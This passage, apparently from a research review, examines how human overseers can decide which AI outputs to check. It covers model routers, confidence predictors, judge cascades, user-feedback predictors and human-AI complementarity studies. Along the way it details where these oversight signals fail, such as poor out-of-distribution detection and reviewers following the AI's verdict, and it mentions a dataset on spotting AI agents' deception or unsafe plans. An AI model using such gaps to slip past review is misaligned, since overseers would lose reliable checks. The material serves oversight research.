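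The same approach initially did poorly as a baseline in *Switchcraft* (Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues, 2026). Their router chooses a model for each tool call by an AI agent, such as an order to buy shares. A call counts as correct only if the function and all its parameters are right, apart from harmless differences in form. The table shows the share of 9,746 test queries that each method answered correctly, using eight models including GPT-5.4, Qwen-3.5-9B and Kimi-K2.5.

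| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| IRT router, cheapest model with P of at least 0.5 | 70.7% |
| Best single model (GPT-5.3-chat) | 75.6% |
| IRT router, model with the highest P | 77.5% |
| Switchcraft, default settings | 78.3% |
| Switchcraft, ignoring cost | 79.8% |

Most of the IRT router's shortfall came from its decision rule. With a threshold of 0.5, it could send a query to a cheap model that was almost as likely to fail as to succeed. When Agarwal and colleagues kept the same predictions but chose the model with the highest predicted chance of success, the IRT router beat every individual model. Switchcraft itself lost about five points when they replaced its calibrated, tuned thresholds with a fixed 0.5. When both routers ignore cost, a gap of 2.3 points remains, probably due more to the text encoder than to the response model. Switchcraft retrains its whole encoder of 67 million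 parameters, while the IRT router trains only 39,000 parameters on top of a frozen encoder.

Switchcraft can also decline to choose a model, which is closer to what an overseer needs. If it estimates too high a chance that all eight models will fail, it returns the query to the agent, which can ask the user for clarification or pass the query to a person. On the main test, Switchcraft declined 9.0% of queries. It caught 56.9% of the queries that no model could answer and wrongly declined 1.0% of the others. On a benchmark outside its training data, it caught only 2.8% of the queries that no model could answer. Agarwal and colleagues call this failing safe, because it wrongly declined only 0.4% of the answerable ones. That is safe for a developer who wants few interruptions, but an overseer who relied on it to find the queries that need a person would miss nearly all of them.

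None of these studies, and no other found so far, uses item response estimates of both a model and its verifier to decide which answers a person should review. The parts exist separately, but nobody has shown that combining them works better than simpler signals such as the model's confidence. A fair test would record the verifier's verdict and a reviewer's answer for each new item, then compare the total cost of errors and reviews under each method. The methods compared should include a simple rule that uses a separate success rate for each type of task.

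### Confidence and past results

IRT predicts success before there is an answer. Once the model has answered, the overseer can also use the answer itself.

The simplest signal of this kind is the model's own confidence. One way to measure it is to show the model its answer, ask whether the answer is correct, and record the probability it gives to "yes". In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) compared this with a separate predictor, the small model Qwen3-8B fine-tuned on eight models' answers to MMLU questions, each marked right or wrong. The predictor reads the question, the answer and the name of the model that gave it, and estimates the probability that the answer is correct.

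| Model that gave the answers | AUC, own confidence | AUC, trained predictor | Calibration error, own confidence | Calibration error, trained predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 0.584 | 0.849 | 0.200 | 0.025 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.643 | 0.876 | 0.042 | 0.017 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.861 | 0.877 | 0.074 | 0.029 |

The predictor was trained without any answers from Phi-3-mini or Qwen3-32B. Some models' own confidence is much more useful than others'. Llama3-70B's confidence ranks its answers only slightly better than chance, while Qwen3-32B's is nearly as good as the trained predictor. Phi-3-mini's confidence is fairly well calibrated but ranks its answers poorly.

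An overseer who tolerates errors in 5% of accepted answers could accept 30.0% more answers from Llama3-70B by using the trained predictor than by using the model's own confidence. The gain over a predictor trained on only one model's results was 10.8%.

Xiao and colleagues found no sign that models have an advantage in predicting whether their own answers are correct. They trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict their own results and each other's. When both were given the answers, Qwen2.5-72B predicted Llama3-70B's results better than Llama3-70B did, probably because it could answer more of the questions correctly. When they were given only the questions, the two were about equally good. An overseer therefore doesn't have to rely on the model that gave an answer to judge whether that answer is correct.

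Knowing which model answered still helps. One version of the predictor received only the question, the chosen option and the model's name, and removing the name reduced its accuracy from 78.9% to 76.3%. An ability estimate contains this kind of information, so a predictor could take θ as an input in place of the name.

The predictor's probabilities needed correction on a new dataset. When Xiao and colleagues applied the MMLU predictor to TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, its AUC was 0.896, as good as that of a predictor trained on TriviaQA. But its calibration error was 0.105, far too large for a decision that depends on whether w is above or below 5%. Adjusting the probabilities with 5% of the TriviaQA data, roughly 700 marked answers, reduced the error to 0.031 without changing the ranking.

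### Escalating when a judge is unsure

A system can also use a verifier's confidence to decide when to call a better verifier. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with JEV, a commercial judge that returns a probability for each possible verdict and writes no explanation. It costs 0.36% as much as GPT-6. In the cascade, JEV compares two answers in both orders and averages the probabilities. If its confidence in the answer it favors is at least 0.9, its verdict stands. Otherwise, GPT-6 decides without seeing JEV's verdict.

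On 1,610 pairs of answers that were not used to choose the threshold, the cascade was right 93.4% of the time, compared with 92.5% for GPT-6 alone, and it cost 41% as much. It escalated 31.5% of the pairs, which contained 85% of JEV's errors. The cascade can be more accurate than GPT-6 because the two judges make different mistakes, and JEV's confidence tends to be low when it is wrong.

The saving depends on how good the first judge is. In a live test on 570 pairs from two new workloads, JEV alone was right 76.1% of the time and GPT-6 90.2%. The cascade matched GPT-6's accuracy exactly, but it escalated 74% of the pairs and saved only a quarter of the fee.

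The same confidence can also correspond to different error rates on different tasks. When JEV's confidence was at least 0.9, it was wrong on 1.8% of pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark of ordinary preferences, and on 5.7% of pairs from JudgeBench, a harder test of correctness. With an error cost of 100 and a review cost of 5, an overseer should accept the first group and review the second. When the wrong answer was written more elaborately, the error rate at that confidence was 7.9%. On long answers judged without any reference text, the AUC of JEV's confidence was 0.498, so no threshold could have separated its errors from its correct verdicts.

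An overseer therefore has to set the threshold using marked examples of the same task. Li and colleagues simulated this with about 100 marked pairs, choosing the cheapest threshold that appeared to lose no more than two points of accuracy compared with GPT-6. In about 45% of the simulations, the chosen threshold lost more than two points on the remaining data. That share fell to about 5% when they required the pessimistic end of a 95% confidence bound to stay within two points, and to below 1% when they also set a separate threshold for each benchmark.

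They escalate to a stronger model and leave a final human stage to future work. They also fix a tolerance for lost accuracy rather than weighing the cost of an error against the cost of escalating. Rules that weigh these costs go back at least to C. K. Chow's 1970 work on when a recognition system should decline to decide. A cascade of two AI judges also can't correct errors that both make. On JudgeBench, GPT-6 was wrong on 15 of the 75 pairs that JEV got wrong.

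*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) adds a statistical guarantee to this kind of cascade. The user chooses a minimum rate of agreement with people. Cheap judges decide the cases on which they are confident enough, stronger judges take the rest, and the system gives no verdict if no judge is confident enough. On part of Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two AI answers is better, GPT-4 almost never reached 80% agreement with people. The cascade guaranteed more than 80% while giving a verdict on almost 80% of the cases, even with much cheaper judges such as Mistral-7B.

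A guarantee of this kind comes from a sample of cases that people have already judged. It covers future inputs only if they come from the same distribution as the sample, and it applies to the average over all accepted cases. Suppose a judge accepts 800 cases of a familiar type, with 90% agreement, and 100 of an unfamiliar type, with 40% agreement. The average is 84%, so the judge meets a target of 80% even though it disagrees with people on most of the unfamiliar cases. If the two types later become equally common among accepted cases, the average falls to 65%. The people may also be wrong, so agreement with them doesn't guarantee correctness.

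The sample has to be fairly large if errors are serious. To show with 95% confidence that no more than 5% of accepted answers are wrong, an overseer needs at least 59 marked answers with no errors, or about 100 with at most one error.

### Predicting which answers users will reject

Marked answers are scarce in practice, and some deployments have only occasional feedback from users. Unell, Fuentes and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Centered Evaluation*, studied a language model that answers questions about patients' records at an academic medical centre. Staff could rate each answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained a simple classifier to predict, before the system answered, whether the answer would get a thumbs-down.

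The best predictor combined the query's text with the user's profession, the department and the model that would answer. Over 19 weeks of new queries, its AUC was 0.719, with a 95% interval of 0.670 to 0.767. With the query's text alone, the AUC was 0.618. The table shows three possible cut-offs for the 427 test queries, of which users rejected 168.

| Cut-off | Queries flagged | Rejected answers caught | Share of flags that were right |
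|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 25 | 22 (13%) | 88% |
| Middle | 263 | 138 (82%) | 52% |
| Loose | 415 | 167 (99%) | 40% |

The strict setting could identify a few queries that the system shouldn't answer, but it misses most of the rejections. The loose setting flags nearly everything. Even with the middle setting, people would have to check 62% of the answers to catch 82% of the rejections, so the predictor saves less work than one might expect from its AUC.

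A rejected answer is also not necessarily wrong. In the cardiology department, physicians rejected 9 of 10 answers, but nurse practitioners rejected only 1 of 40. When physicians gave reasons, they mentioned false statements and missing clinical details. Unell and colleagues suggest that the two groups expect different levels of detail. In many-facet Rasch terms, the physicians may be more severe raters. An overseer would have to separate the raters' severity from the quality of the answers before using such feedback to estimate errors.

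The feedback also covers only 1.6% of the 74,729 interactions. If people are more likely to leave a rating when they are annoyed, the 39% rejection rate in the test data is far above the true rate for all queries. A predictor trained on these ratings could still rank queries usefully, but the overseer couldn't use its probabilities in the cost rule.

### How well people judge the items they receive

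Routing an answer to a person helps only if the person does better than the AI on that item. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) with 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers. An AI fact-checker with a search engine judged each sentence as accurate or inaccurate 50 times, and its confidence was the share of valid judgements that agreed with the majority. People recruited online also judged every sentence, and the researchers took the majority vote of about 5.5 ratings per sentence.

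The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences and people on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using people's verdicts on those sentences and the AI's on the rest gave 89.3% accuracy. The researchers picked the 62% threshold because it gave nearly the best accuracy on these same sentences, so the gain would probably be a little smaller on new ones.

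Whether that gain is worth paying for depends on how many people check each sentence. If an error costs 100, raising accuracy from 60.5% to 71.3% saves 10.8 per sentence. If each rating costs 5, a majority vote of 5.5 ratings costs 27.5, which is more than it saves. A single rating was right 69.3% of the time in a later round, so it would save about 9 for a cost of 5.

When reviewers also saw the AI's search results and selected quotations, the accuracy of the combined system rose further, to 91.3%. This evidence raised the accuracy of individual ratings from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's judgement was correct, and did not reduce it when the AI was wrong. When reviewers saw the AI's reasoning and verdict as well, they did better where the AI was right but worse where it was wrong, because they tended to follow it. An overseer should therefore show reviewers the evidence without the verdict.

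Later studies on a wider range of tasks found less benefit. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), combining human and AI judgements improved accuracy by only 0.4 points over the AI alone. People were right and the AI wrong on just 8.9% of the items, which limits what any routing method could gain.

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 safety-related items, such as spotting deception or unsafe plans by AI agents. The majority vote of three people was right on 62.5% of items, and Claude Sonnet was right on 65.3%. The majority was right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of items, so a perfect router would have reached 78.0%. But across the 260 combinations of dataset, confidence signal and pairing that the researchers tested, routing was on average 0.3 percentage points less accurate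 than the better of the two sources alone, even when they picked the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the test results.

The worked example depends heavily on its assumption of perfect reviewers. When Sonnet was wrong, the majority of three people was right only 36.7% of the time. When Sonnet was right, the majority was wrong about 24% of the time. If those rates were the same on all items, replacing Sonnet's answer with the majority's would improve accuracy only where Sonnet had more than a 39% chance of being wrong, even if the reviews were free. With an error cost of 100 and three ratings at 5 each, that chance would have to exceed 64%, compared with 5% for a single rating from a perfect reviewer. Experts would presumably do better than these online workers, but the overseer has to measure how much better.

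AI assistance can make reviewers worse on the items the AI gets wrong, which are where review matters most. In one condition that Shi and colleagues tested, people saw three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short reason. Where Sonnet was wrong, people's majority answer was right 20.6% of the time, compared with 36.7% without assistance. Overall accuracy barely changed, because people did better where Sonnet was right. That improvement doesn't help a routing system, which could have used Sonnet's answer on those items anyway. The comparison was not randomised, but the result is consistent with the fact-checking study, in which people tended to follow the AI's verdict.

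Reviewers also change with experience. In a third round of their study, Jain and colleagues found that individual accuracy without assistance had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Showing the evidence no longer helped on the low-confidence sentences, and showing the AI's verdict and confidence made people less accurate than they were alone. An overseer can track such changes by mixing items with known answers into the reviewers' work. Those items should resemble the ones the router sends to people, because easier items would make the reviews look more valuable than they are.
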